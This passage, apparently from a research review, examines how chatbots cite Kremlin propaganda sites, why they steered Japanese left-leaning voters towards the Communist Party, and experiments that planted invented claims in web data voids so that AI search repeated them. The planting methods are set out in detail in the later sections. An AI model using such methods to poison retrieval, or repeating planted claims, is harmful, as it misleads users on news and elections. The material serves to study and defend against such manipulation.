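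This is good evidence against grooming in which the flood of articles changes what a model has learned or takes over search results across the board. It is weaker evidence against grooming through retrieval. A Pravda page about a famous claim has to compete with fact-checks from Reuters and AP, while a page about an obscure claim may have no competition. If flooding the web with articles worked only for claims that other sources hadn't covered, the researchers would see the same pattern.

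They thought the network was unlikely to be targeting those gaps, because its sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But when a network publishes 10,000 articles a day, some will be the only pages on their subject even without targeting. There was a Pravda story to find because the network publishes so much, and it got through because other pages were lacking. Experimenters have since tested this mechanism more directly by planting pages in data voids they created themselves.

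The researchers call their study preliminary and say it covers few claims and models. They couldn't rule out that the chatbots made up some answers. They doubt this happened because they found no invented web addresses, and because different chatbots supported the same false claims, which the chatbots were unlikely to have invented independently.

### Counting links to state media

Data voids may not fully explain why chatbots cite Pravda. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security think tank, found some cases where chatbots cited it on subjects that every newspaper covers. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026) describes how FDD put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in October and November 2025. For each conflict, FDD used 20 basic questions covering breaking news, history and analysis, each in one neutral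 and two slanted versions. Every prompt ended with "Cite your sources."

FDD found state-aligned media in 57% of the responses. On neutral questions about Ukraine, Pravda and the Russian state news agency TASS appeared in 20%. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures in the war, Claude cited Pravda, although the same search on Google returned no Pravda page in the first 100 results. FDD says Claude uses a different search engine, Brave, so the network's pages may rank higher there than on Google. Casualty figures are not an obscure subject, so this example suggests that chatbots sometimes cite Pravda even when better pages exist, though a single example can't show how common this is.

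The 57% figure depends heavily on including Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government mostly funds. FDD defines state-aligned media as outlets that follow a government's agenda and lack editorial independence, and its regional experts judged each source by hand. They left out the BBC, which has public funding but makes its own editorial decisions. They included Al Jazeera because of its funding, its ties to Qatar's ruling family and the country's lack of press freedom. Others would classify sources differently, since an Al Jazeera report on a ceasefire is very different from a Pravda story about secret laboratories.

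Siskind writes that the models pointed users to Al Jazeera 52% of the time. If that is a share of the same responses as the 57% that cited any state-aligned outlet, only about 5% of responses cited another such outlet without also citing Al Jazeera. But it is uncertain what the 52% is a share of. Three models answering 180 questions would give about 540 responses, so 52% would be about 280, but the memo reports only 228 Al Jazeera citations in total.

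Asking for sources probably raised the figure too, because it tends to make a chatbot search more and show more links. Each link is another chance to include a state outlet, as it was for partisan lookalikes in the election audits.

FDD says chatbots cite state media because these outlets are free to read and publish a great deal, while many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' findings on blocking fit this explanation. Siskind treats Al Jazeera's presence in answers to pro-Israel questions as proof of successful generative engine optimisation, but a large free archive on the Middle East would have the same effect without optimisation. Siskind also acknowledges that chatbots' answers are often more balanced than the pages they cite, so the 57% figure doesn't mean 57% of the answers contained propaganda.

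ISD got a much lower figure by counting only Russian sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that when ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the invasion of Ukraine in five languages, almost one-fifth of responses cited sources attributed to the Russian state. This is close to FDD's 20% for Pravda and TASS on neutral Ukraine questions. The two organisations used different questions, so the match may be partly luck. But the comparison shows how much of FDD's higher total came from other conflicts, wordings and outlets.

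Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news and found state-controlled media in 35% of foreign-policy answers. A figure like this would depend heavily on whether Al Jazeera counts as state-controlled. The same study produced two figures on election answers that are easy to confuse with the 35%. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error and that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. An answer could count toward the 90% without containing anything false or citing a state outlet.

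### Claims from a sanctioned organisation

The British think tank Demos tested whether chatbots would accept lurid claims from one propaganda outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including the claim that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products, and put them to five models in English, German and French.

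*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the responses endorsed a propaganda claim or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. The failure rate is 47.5% if the first two groups both count as failures, but at most 16.6% if only endorsements count.

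Demos chose claims that mainstream outlets would publish only to debunk, so these were close to data voids by design. The choice of models also matters. OpenAI replied that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral, the French AI company, also distinguished the raw model Demos used from its finished product. These replies make it harder to say what a member of the public would have seen, though they don't excuse the answers.

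Few of these audits compare chatbots with what people would find otherwise. NPR and NewsGuard did so in August 2026 and found that chatbots failed less often than both search engines and the AI summaries above search results. A person who switches from a chatbot to an ordinary search may therefore see more propaganda.

### Six thousand questions about Ukraine

Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University thought that earlier audits had too few questions and too little explanation of how those were chosen, so they automated the whole process in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026). Their software samples documented Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, writes questions from both, puts them to five prominent models and classifies the answers. The paper came out as a preprint in May 2026 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy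 of Sciences* that December.

The software asked 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 responses, so each model answered each question about three times on average. It recorded three outcomes separately. For example, if the Kremlin falsely claimed that Ukraine had blown up one of its own bridges, an answer that said Ukraine destroyed the bridge would be aligned with the propaganda. One that said only "Moscow blames Ukraine for the explosion" would present the Kremlin's perspective without correcting it. One that linked to a Pravda page about the bridge would cite a propaganda outlet, even if its text called the story false.

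In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro report that answers aligned with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time, even on questions about those narratives, and less often still on ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's perspective also questioned it, but the rest left it unchallenged. Models sometimes cited the Pravda network but cited reliable news sources far more often.

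No model did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. Alyukov and colleagues had found a similar split a year and a half earlier, when Copilot cited Pravda most and Gemini confirmed the most false claims. A ranking of chatbots' resistance to propaganda therefore depends on which failure the researchers count. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes an Estonian Language Institute benchmark that ranks dozens of models by whether they avoid taking positions on subjects Russia uses in its strategic narratives. A model that reports both sides without comment might do well on that benchmark and badly on Greene and Shapiro's second measure.

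Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they lacked scale, but the choice of questions explains more. Small samples make results less certain, but they should produce some figures that are too low as well as some that are too high, and the small Harvard study got one of the lowest. NewsGuard and Demos picked claims because they were propaganda, and FDD picked three conflicts in which governments invest heavily in promoting their own version of events. Greene and Shapiro also based some of their questions on propaganda, but they drew it from a much wider pool and reported the results for ordinary questions separately.

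The audit's scale makes its estimates more precise. With 6,000 questions, chance would move a rate near 10% by less than one percentage point. But scale doesn't correct errors in the software that classifies the answers. If that software tended to miss subtle agreement with the Kremlin, it would do so across all 90,000 responses.

### One set of answers, several rates

A single set of answers can produce nearly the whole range of published figures. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot 100 questions about a border war. Forty of them concern a false claim that one government has spread, and the other 60 are ordinary questions about the war. The answers fall into seven groups:

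| Group | What the answer does | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cites only independent news and leaves out the false claim | 40 |
| B | Cites a foreign broadcaster with government funding, for accurate facts | 25 |
| C | Cites the government's news agency and says the claim is false | 12 |
| D | Cites a covert propaganda site and treats the claim as one side of a debate | 8 |
| E | Cites the covert site and states the claim as true | 5 |
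| F | States the claim as true without a link | 4 |
| G | Declines to answer | 6 |

An audit that counts links to state-aligned sites, including the broadcaster, would find them in 50% of answers (groups B to E). The figure would be 25% without the broadcaster and 13% for the covert site alone. An audit of the text would find the claim mentioned in 29% of answers (C to F), left unrefuted in 17% (D to F) and stated as true in 9% (E and F). Only 5% of answers both state the claim as true and link to the covert site. Of these figures, this one comes closest to showing that the site misled the chatbot.

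All of these rates are correct. The 50% is comparable to FDD's figure, the 17% to Demos's, and the 9% to the main results of Alyukov and of Greene and Shapiro. Changing the questions would also change the rates. If the researcher had asked only the 40 questions about the false claim, the chatbot would have stated it as true in 22.5% of its answers instead of 9%, though it would be no less reliable.

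Refusals can also change the measured rate of false answers. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* describes a NewsGuard audit of false claims on controversial news topics. The share of responses that spread these claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while the share of prompts that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the prompts they did answer, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%, so roughly half of the increase came from chatbots becoming more willing to reply. Users were still worse off, but the increase doesn't show that the propaganda had become twice as effective.

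### Rare questions

A low average can include a small group of questions on which chatbots do very badly. If a share *s* of the questions falls into data voids, the overall rate is

overall rate = *s* × (rate in voids) + (1 − *s*) × (rate elsewhere)

Suppose one in ten propaganda questions falls into a void, and a chatbot accepts the false claim half the time there but only 3% of the time elsewhere. Its overall rate would be 7.7%, below Greene and Shapiro's 10%. A chatbot that accepted 7.7% of false claims on every subject would have the same overall rate, but people asking about a void would be much better off using it.

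The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that rates websites for disinformation risk, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked only about data voids, in this case subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly mention. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

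GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer went on to reject it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% of all 128 answers for Claude and 34% for Mistral. These shares of all answers are the ones to compare with Greene and Shapiro's figures. They are still at least twice as high, as one would expect, because GDI chose its questions for their lack of good sources.

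One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not, but Russian state-aligned sites had reported that it had. Claude attributed the report to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. GDI asked Mistral the question eight times and got four kinds of answer, ranging from finding no evidence that Russia had captured the village to stating the capture as fact. If GDI repeated every question eight times, its 128 answers per model cover only 16 questions, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

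Counting links would have misrepresented the two models. Claude read more Russian state-aligned pages than Mistral did but used fewer of them in its answers, and one of its two web search methods left no citations. GDI had to read the answers to work out where the claims had come from.

A question that few people ask may be the one that matters most to a particular person. Hardly anyone outside Ukraine will ask about Volnoye, but people with relatives nearby might ask mostly about that. Questions about a rumour on its first day, before any newspaper has checked it, are also rare but can matter a lot to the people asking. In a large random sample, such questions would barely affect the overall result.

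An average over several languages can also hide differences between them. Euronews (2026) reports that when the research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda claims, the chance of a false answer depended on the language of the question. In a later audit of pro-Beijing claims, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated them in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. In one case, Copilot supported a false story about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president by citing an English-language site from a network of 13 fake news sites. Differences in search results between languages may explain some of the gap, but training may also contribute, since models learn partly from state media. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes this for China.

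An answer can be slanted without making false claims. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) compared how models wrote about the war in Ukraine, including their emotional language, framing of events and choice of place names ("Kiev" or "Kyiv"). Individual models had leanings that persisted across prompts, including models that looked neutral on standard tests of factual accuracy. An audit that checks only for false claims or state outlets would miss an answer that favours Moscow through wording and framing but has correct facts and links only to reputable newspapers.

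## A voting-advice experiment in Japan

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, found that chatbots steered left-leaning voters in Japan towards one small party, then looked for the web pages that might be responsible. The propaganda audits worked in the opposite direction, starting with a known false claim and searching chatbots' answers for it. The paper is the fullest attempt so far to trace a skewed political answer to its sources. The skew is well documented, but the paper's own follow-up tests weaken its explanation of the cause.

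The occasion for the experiment was Japan's snap election for the lower house of parliament on 8 February 2026. The prime minister called it four days before the 13-day campaign began, and parties published their manifestos only days before the vote, so people had little time to compare eleven parties. Some turned to chatbots. Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election* describes a 42-year-old company employee in Tokyo who asked ChatGPT about the candidates' chances in his home constituency. He sometimes suspected it was telling him what he wanted to hear, so he told it to answer as a neutral third party.

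### How the experiment worked

Miyazaki and Hall studied the proportional part of the election, in which people vote for a party instead of a candidate. Each query described an invented voter by gender, region and type of area (urban or rural), listed the eleven parties, and asked the model to search the web and choose a party. Most of the voters also stated a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues. With a control group that stated no opinion, this made 25 conditions. On constitutional amendment, for example, the left-leaning voter feared that a change could lead to war and wanted to protect Article 9, the clause that renounces war.

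Two genders, two types of area, 11 regions and 25 conditions give 1,100 different voters. The researchers sent all of them to each model once a day during the last week of the campaign. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched only the web and one that also searched X. Four of them ran on seven days and GPT-4o Mini on five, because of technical errors:

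(4 × 7 + 5) × 1,100 = 36,300 queries

The effect of an opinion is the difference between two percentages:

effect = share of answers recommending a party when the voter has the opinion − share when the voter has none

If a model recommends the Communists to 2% of voters with no stated opinion and to 90% of those who oppose nuclear power, the effect of opposing nuclear power is 88 percentage points. The researchers estimated these effects with a regression, but every combination of traits appeared equally often, so the results are close to what simple subtraction would give. In March they ran a smaller version of the test on four more powerful models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

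### What the models recommended

Voters' policy opinions affected the models' recommendations far more than their demographics did. Miyazaki and Hall report swings of 50 to 98 percentage points for policy opinions and 0.5 to 7 points for demographics. The range for policy opinions covers the issues with the strongest effects, and some opinions moved the results much less. The range for demographics comes from gender, since every model recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) slightly less often to women. Region rarely made a difference, though GPT-4o Mini recommended the LDP nine points more often to voters in Hokuriku-Shinetsu than to those in Tokyo.

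Support for amending the constitution raised LDP recommendations by 50 to 68 percentage points, and opposition to it raised Japanese Communist Party (JCP) recommendations by 37 to 98. The table shows how eight of the 12 left-leaning opinions changed the JCP's share, in percentage points.

| Left-leaning opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini | Grok without X search | Grok with X search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
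| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 | +100 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | +57 | +67 | +85 | +91 | +92 |
| Keep the constitution as it is | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 | +98 |
| Put welfare before defence spending | +58 | +66 | +70 | +74 | +87 |
| Move away from nuclear power | +75 | +28 | +32 | +91 | +67 |
| Build closer ties with China | +1 | +60 | +42 | 0 | +1 |
| Cut the consumption tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 | 0 |
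| Accept more foreign workers | +1 | −7 | +6 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of all 12 issues | +29 | +53 | +48 | +60 | +59 |

All five models favoured the Japanese Communist Party for left-leaning voters, but not on every issue. They were hardly more likely to recommend it to voters who wanted a lower consumption tax or more foreign workers, although the party leaned towards both. For voters who wanted more foreign workers, GPT-5 Mini instead recommended the Liberal Democratic Party 72 points more often. This may be because the statement on foreign workers began with companies going bankrupt for lack of labour, which sounds more like a business group's argument than a left-wing party's.

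The JCP is a small party that won 4.40% of the proportional vote and fell from eight seats to four, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP halves number of seats in February 8 general election* (2026). The newer models favoured it too. In the March test, with web search on, a left-leaning opinion raised its share of recommendations by 39 to 60 points.

Voters who stated no opinion got quite different advice. GPT-4o Mini and the two versions of Grok recommended the LDP to 41% to 50% of them, somewhat above the party's 36.7% share of the proportional vote. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused to choose a party for 55% and 66% of these voters, and recommended the LDP to fewer than 5%. The refusals explain only part of the LDP's low share, although Miyazaki and Hall attribute it to them. When GPT-5 Mini did choose a party, it picked the LDP about 10% of the time and the JCP about 16%. Gemini picked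 the LDP about 14% of the time and the JCP about 4%. GPT-5 Mini may therefore have leaned towards the JCP even when voters stated no opinion, but the other models recommended the party to fewer than 2% of these voters.

GPT-5 Mini also refused right-leaning voters more often than left-leaning ones, at 21% versus 16%. It refused 38% of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers, while Grok never refused anyone.

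### Several parties with the same position

Wherever the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) took a left-leaning position, at least one other party took the same one, usually the Social Democratic Party (SDP) and often Reiwa Shinsengumi, a newer left-wing party. Miyazaki and Hall checked the parties' positions on ten issues against a questionnaire by the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, and on the other two against manifesto summaries. The overlap was clearest on banning corporate donations, which seven of the eleven parties clearly favoured, including the far-right Sanseito, but Grok recommended the JCP to practically every voter who wanted a ban. On China, the JCP's answer was neutral and the SDP supported closer ties, yet GPT-5 Mini and Gemini recommended the JCP to many pro-China voters.

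A conventional voting-advice website scores each party by its distance from the voter. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used such a score to check the advice that Gemini 3 Flash gave to 6,022 respondents from a German election survey:

match with party *j* = −Σ *wᵢ* · |*xᵢ* − *zᵢⱼ*|

Here *xᵢ* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *zᵢⱼ* is the party's position, and *wᵢ* is how much the voter cares about the issue. Perfect agreement on every issue gives a score of zero, and each disagreement lowers it.

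The Japanese voters each stated an opinion on only one issue. For someone who opposes nuclear power, the JCP, Reiwa, the SDP and the small Tax Cut Coalition all score zero under the formula. The prompt required one name, so the model had to break the tie some other way. If one of the four has a slight advantage and the model picks it every time, the recommendation becomes nearly unanimous. Effects of 90 points or more could therefore come from a small advantage for the Communists.

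The order of the names could have broken some ties. The prompt listed the JCP fifth, Reiwa sixth and the SDP ninth, so a model that stopped at the first good match would have chosen the JCP over the other two. List order doesn't explain the result on corporate donations, because two parties that wanted a ban, the Centrist Reform Coalition and Nippon Ishin, were second and third on the list. The models might also have guessed the voter's views on other issues, but a voter with left-wing views on every issue would have been closest to the SDP, which had the most left-leaning average in the questionnaire.

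The German voters in Atkinson and Saproza's study gave their positions on three issues and rated each issue's importance, which made ties less likely and gave the researchers a benchmark that Miyazaki and Hall lacked. Gemini's advice matched the formula's for just under 70% of respondents. It recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke, a left-wing party. If language models generally sent left-wing voters to the party furthest to the left, Gemini should have recommended Die Linke more often than the formula did. The cause in Japan is therefore more likely to be something about Japan's parties or the text written about them, though the two studies used different models and prompts.

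### The open website and the blocked newspapers

Miyazaki and Hall think the cause is the sources the models could access. The JCP publishes a newspaper, Shimbun Akahata ("Red Flag"), on its own website, with regular articles on defence, labour and parliament. Japan's major newspapers use robots.txt to keep AI crawlers out. A model searching for parties' policies would therefore find many JCP articles and little independent reporting.

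The researchers call the party's website "fully open", but it advertises a paid electronic edition in which subscribers can read every article. The advertisement appears on a free article from November 2026, しんぶん赤旗's *日本共産党第３０回大会議案* (2026), which reports the party's call for an international agreement to stop the race to develop AI. The site still offers far more free text than a crawler would get from a newspaper that blocks it.

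The links in the models' answers give some support to this explanation. Miyazaki and Hall counted them by domain for the models that regularly showed any:

| Model | Links to the JCP's site | Rank of the JCP's site | Most-linked domain | Most common main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 3,637 | 2nd | TV Asahi's news site (4,828) | Party sites, in 42% of answers |
| Grok, web only | 2,929 | 2nd | Nikkei (5,922) | National newspapers, in 48% |
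| Grok, web and X | 2,734 | 3rd | X (6,194) | National newspapers, in 41% |

A chart in the paper gives somewhat higher counts, but the ranking is the same. About one in six of GPT-5 Mini's links went to the JCP's site, as did about one in 12 of Grok's. Gemini showed only 15 links, in 0.1% of its answers, so its sources are unknown.

Links to the JCP's site could also be a result of the recommendation, since a model that recommends a party may well link to that party's policies as support. The paper's results imply that the web-only Grok recommended the JCP in about 30% of all its answers, so it had many occasions to do this. But it recommended the LDP almost as often, and the LDP's site was not among its five most-linked domains. This suggests that the JCP's site was unusually useful to Grok or easy for it to reach, but it doesn't show whether the site changed the recommendation. The counts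 also don't separate Akahata, the party's newspaper, from the party's ordinary policy pages, because they share one domain.

Grok fits the second half of the explanation poorly. It linked mostly to national newspapers, above all Nikkei, yet left-leaning opinions moved its recommendations towards the JCP at least as strongly as they moved any other model's. Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge that the citation patterns don't explain the differences between models' recommendations. A link to Nikkei doesn't prove that Grok had access to the whole article, so its answers may have lacked the detailed reporting even when they linked to it.

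Newspapers have had trouble keeping AI systems off their sites. Publishers complained in the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) that AI services listed their articles as references even though their robots.txt rules prohibited crawling. The association later told a government panel, in *「生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード」策定に対する意見* (2026), that such rules fail because some AI companies ignore them, disguise their crawlers or don't disclose the crawlers' names, and others get the text from a third party. Yomiuri, Asahi and Nikkei sued Perplexity in August 2025, but Miyazaki and Hall's experiment did not include Perplexity's models.

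Google is a special case because it indexes pages for ordinary search and AI search together. The publishers say they cannot block its AI search from using their articles without also disappearing from its ordinary search results, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese newspaper group demands government build system for blocking AI searches* (2026). If that applied to the search tool Gemini used here, Gemini should have had better access to newspapers than its rivals. A left-leaning opinion still raised the JCP's share of its answers by 48 points on average.

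### News or public relations

A model might also give Akahata too much weight because it mistakes a party's newspaper for an independent one. To test this, Miyazaki and Hall gave four models 30 web addresses and asked them to label each as news media or public relations. The list had seven newspapers, six television networks, news pages from all eleven parties and six decoys, including a university and a pop group. Each model labeled the list 100 times with web search and 100 times without it, and the addresses were in a new order each time.

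The models almost always labelled newspapers and television networks correctly, but made more mistakes with party pages. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, his own account of the study, Hall (2026) writes that they "frequently classified JCP's site as independent journalism". The paper's results are more uneven. Each search setting had 44 combinations of 11 party pages and four models, and the error rate reached 50% in only two of them. Both appear to involve GPT-4o Mini, which labelled one page, apparently Akahata, as news in more than 90% of runs. The other three models seem to have done so in 2% to 36% of runs.

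These results don't fit the recommendations well. GPT-4o Mini was the most likely to call Akahata news, but left-leaning opinions moved it least towards the JCP. Grok usually classified the page as public relations but recommended the party much more often. A model could still rely on a page it classifies as partisan, especially if it finds nothing else, in which case the supply of pages would matter more than how the model labels them.

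The paper acknowledges that calling Akahata news isn't plainly wrong either. The site has a masthead, signed editorials and ordinary news articles. When Donald Trump endorsed Japan's prime minister two days before the vote, Akahata's report looked much like those of Nikkei and TV Asahi. Akahata's web address also begins with the party's domain, whereas the partisan sites that looked like news outlets in the American audits concealed who ran them.

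### The same questions without web search

If open web pages caused the pattern, it should fade when the models can't search. On 11 March, Miyazaki and Hall tested four of the original models again on the 1,100 voters, once with web search and once without. Left-leaning opinions still raised the JCP's share in every model. Without search, the effect was as strong as before or slightly stronger for GPT-4o Mini and Grok, but much weaker for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini.

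Six days later, the researchers ran the same comparison on the newer models. Without search, the effect of a left-leaning opinion rose from 56 to 60 points for GPT-5.4, and fell from 46 to 40 for Grok 4.20 and from 43 to 42 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 96 of 100 queries without search, so it couldn't be compared. These estimates are rough because each compares 48 left-leaning voters with only four who had no opinion. Still, the small changes suggest that live search did not cause most of the pattern in these models.

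The researchers write that the link between left-leaning opinions and the JCP seems to be "a structural feature of these models" and not a response to web search. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which attributes the same link to the party's open website and the blocked newspapers. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), attributes the results to the sources that models can access and omits the tests without search.

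Access to sources could still affect the models' answers through training. The models may have learned from Akahata's free articles but not from articles behind paywalls. Crawler blocking is a less likely cause for GPT-4o Mini because its training text ends in October 2023, when blocking was still much rarer in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' international sample. If Japanese newspapers were similar, most of their free articles were still open to crawlers when OpenAI collected that text.

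The party's reputation is another possible explanation. The JCP was founded in 1922 and has opposed changes to the constitution for decades, while Reiwa was founded only in 2019. Decades of newspaper articles, textbooks and encyclopedia entries could lead a model to associate "protect Article 9" with the Communists, even without any text from Akahata. This would also fit the exceptions. Cutting the consumption tax is less distinctive of the JCP because it is a popular promise across Japanese politics, and five other parties wanted to reduce the tax permanently or abolish it.

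The pattern may also have different causes with and without search. The Centrist Reform Coalition, the largest party left of the LDP, formed only in January 2026 from a merger of two older parties. Most of the models had finished training before then, so without search they had no information about its policies and one fewer serious alternative to the JCP to recommend. With search, they could look up the coalition, so something else must have kept them from recommending it.

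Web search probably strengthened the preference for the JCP in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. What the other models with usable results learned in training seems to have been enough to produce that preference.

### Grok with and without X

The two versions of Grok show what happened when the researchers added a source instead of removing one. The underlying model was the same, and the only difference in the prompt was an instruction to search "the web and X" instead of just the web. Access to X changed each party's overall share by less than two points:

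| Party | Change with X search (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reiwa | +1.9 |
| Team Mirai | +0.7 |
| SDP | +0.6 |
| Centrist Reform Coalition | +0.5 |
| Conservative Party | +0.4 |
| JCP | −1.0 |
| LDP | −1.4 |

Miyazaki and Hall call this a modest shift to the left, since Reiwa and the SDP together gained more than the JCP lost. It could also count as a shift from established parties to smaller ones. The preference for the JCP was just as strong in the version that searched only the web, so access to X didn't cause it.

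Grok's recommendations changed more on single issues than across the whole test, where the changes nearly cancelled out. Among voters who opposed nuclear power, Grok recommended the JCP to about 92% without X and 67% with it. Among those who wanted married couples to be able to keep separate surnames, the JCP's share rose with X, from about 30% to 46%. Posts on X may therefore have considerably affected the advice some voters received.

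The direction surprised the researchers because Americans often describe X as a right-leaning platform. The researchers suggest that Japan is different because X is the most widely used social network there, according to a government report, and candidates of every kind post on it. Grok would then find a broad range of Japanese politics on X. The paper doesn't analyze the posts Grok retrieved, so this explanation is a guess. The American description also concerns X's content in general, and no matching American experiment has compared Grok with and without X search.

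A newer version of Grok behaved differently in an American test from October 2026. The research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of 479 US races, with web search on and no information about the voter. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when Grok chose between the two main parties, it picked the Republican about 92% of the time, and GPT picked the Democrat about 97% of the time. This test did not isolate the effect of X either, so Grok's preference could come from its training, its web results or its instructions.

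### How to separate the explanations

Miyazaki and Hall compared models with search on and off, which adds or removes all the search results at once. A more precise test would keep search on and change only one kind of page. Researchers would first save the pages that each query returns. Miyazaki and Thompson tracked the returned pages in their Senate study.

The researchers would then give the saved pages back to the model in four versions:

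| | Newspapers as headlines and extracts | Newspapers in full |
|---|---|---|
| **With the JCP's pages** | A | B |
| **Without the JCP's pages** | C | D |

Comparing the JCP's share in A and C would show the effect of the party's own pages, and comparing A and B would show the effect of blocking newspapers. If Miyazaki and Hall are right about both, the share should be highest in A and fall in B and C. If all four versions gave about the same result, the cause would have to be something other than the pages.

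The experiment should also give each voter two or three opinions, so that fewer parties tie. A voter who wants to keep the constitution and build closer ties with China fits the SDP better than the JCP, so a model that still recommended the JCP would be making a mistake rather than breaking a tie. Shuffling the list of parties for every query would remove any advantage a party gets from its place in the list.

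Researchers could test the effect of reputation by replacing the parties' names with letters and giving the model a short summary of each platform. If the JCP lost its lead when it was labeled "Party E", its name must have accounted for much of that lead. But the model could have learned what the name stands for from Akahata or from other writing about the party. Separating the effects of these two sources would require training otherwise identical models with and without Akahata's articles.

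## Experiments with planted web pages and comments

The Japanese Communist Party's positions appear on so many web pages that Miyazaki and Hall could not trace a recommendation to any one page. Other researchers have avoided this problem by making up a claim that appears nowhere else, adding it to a page and asking AI systems about the subject. If an answer contains the claim, the AI system almost certainly got it from that page.

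In 2026, a BBC technology journalist named Germain tried this informally by publishing an article on a little-visited personal website. The article gave a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain in first place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Futurism reports that Claude did not repeat it. One page was enough here, but no other page contradicted it, and a single test can't show how often this works.

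### Five kinds of data void

Germain had created a data void and filled it. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in May 2018. *Data Voids* (2018), published by the American research institute Data & Society, illustrates the idea by comparing searches for "basketball" and "underwater basket weaving". The 2019 edition (Golebiewski and boyd) lists five kinds of void, and Guerra and colleagues invented claims to fit each of them.

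| Kind of void | How it arises | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for an event before reporters have covered it | Small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red |
| Strategic new terms | Someone coins a phrase and publishes pages about it | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", places without sensors or tracking |
| Outdated terms | Writers abandon a term that people still search for | "Heart balm actions", an old type of lawsuit, as a new protection for pregnant women |
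| Fragmented concepts | Different wordings of one subject lead to separate sets of pages | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication |
| Problematic queries | Reputable pages don't address a loaded or disturbing question | Governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas |

Golebiewski and boyd point out that most data voids do no harm until something makes many people search for the same term. For example, an unknown candidate's name can be a void for years, then matter a great deal in the week the candidate wins a primary.

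### One planted page for each of 56 subjects

Guerra and colleagues drafted 90 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology and kept 56. They dropped claims that could harm a stranger who came across them, and claims on subjects ChatGPT could already find plenty of material about. For each one they kept, ChatGPT wrote a web page of 700 to 1,000 words with invented names and statistics, so that the page's content would be easy to recognise in an answer. Before publishing any pages, the researchers asked ChatGPT about 23 of the subjects. It denied 17 of the claims and connected the other six to real concepts, but gave none of the invented details.

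The researchers published 20 pages on an established website that search engines already visited (high visibility), 21 on new sites that they reported to Google (medium visibility), and 15 on new sites that they left search engines to find (low visibility). After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every subject in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. This gave 504 answers (56 subjects × 3 chatbots × 3 tones). They later took all the pages down.

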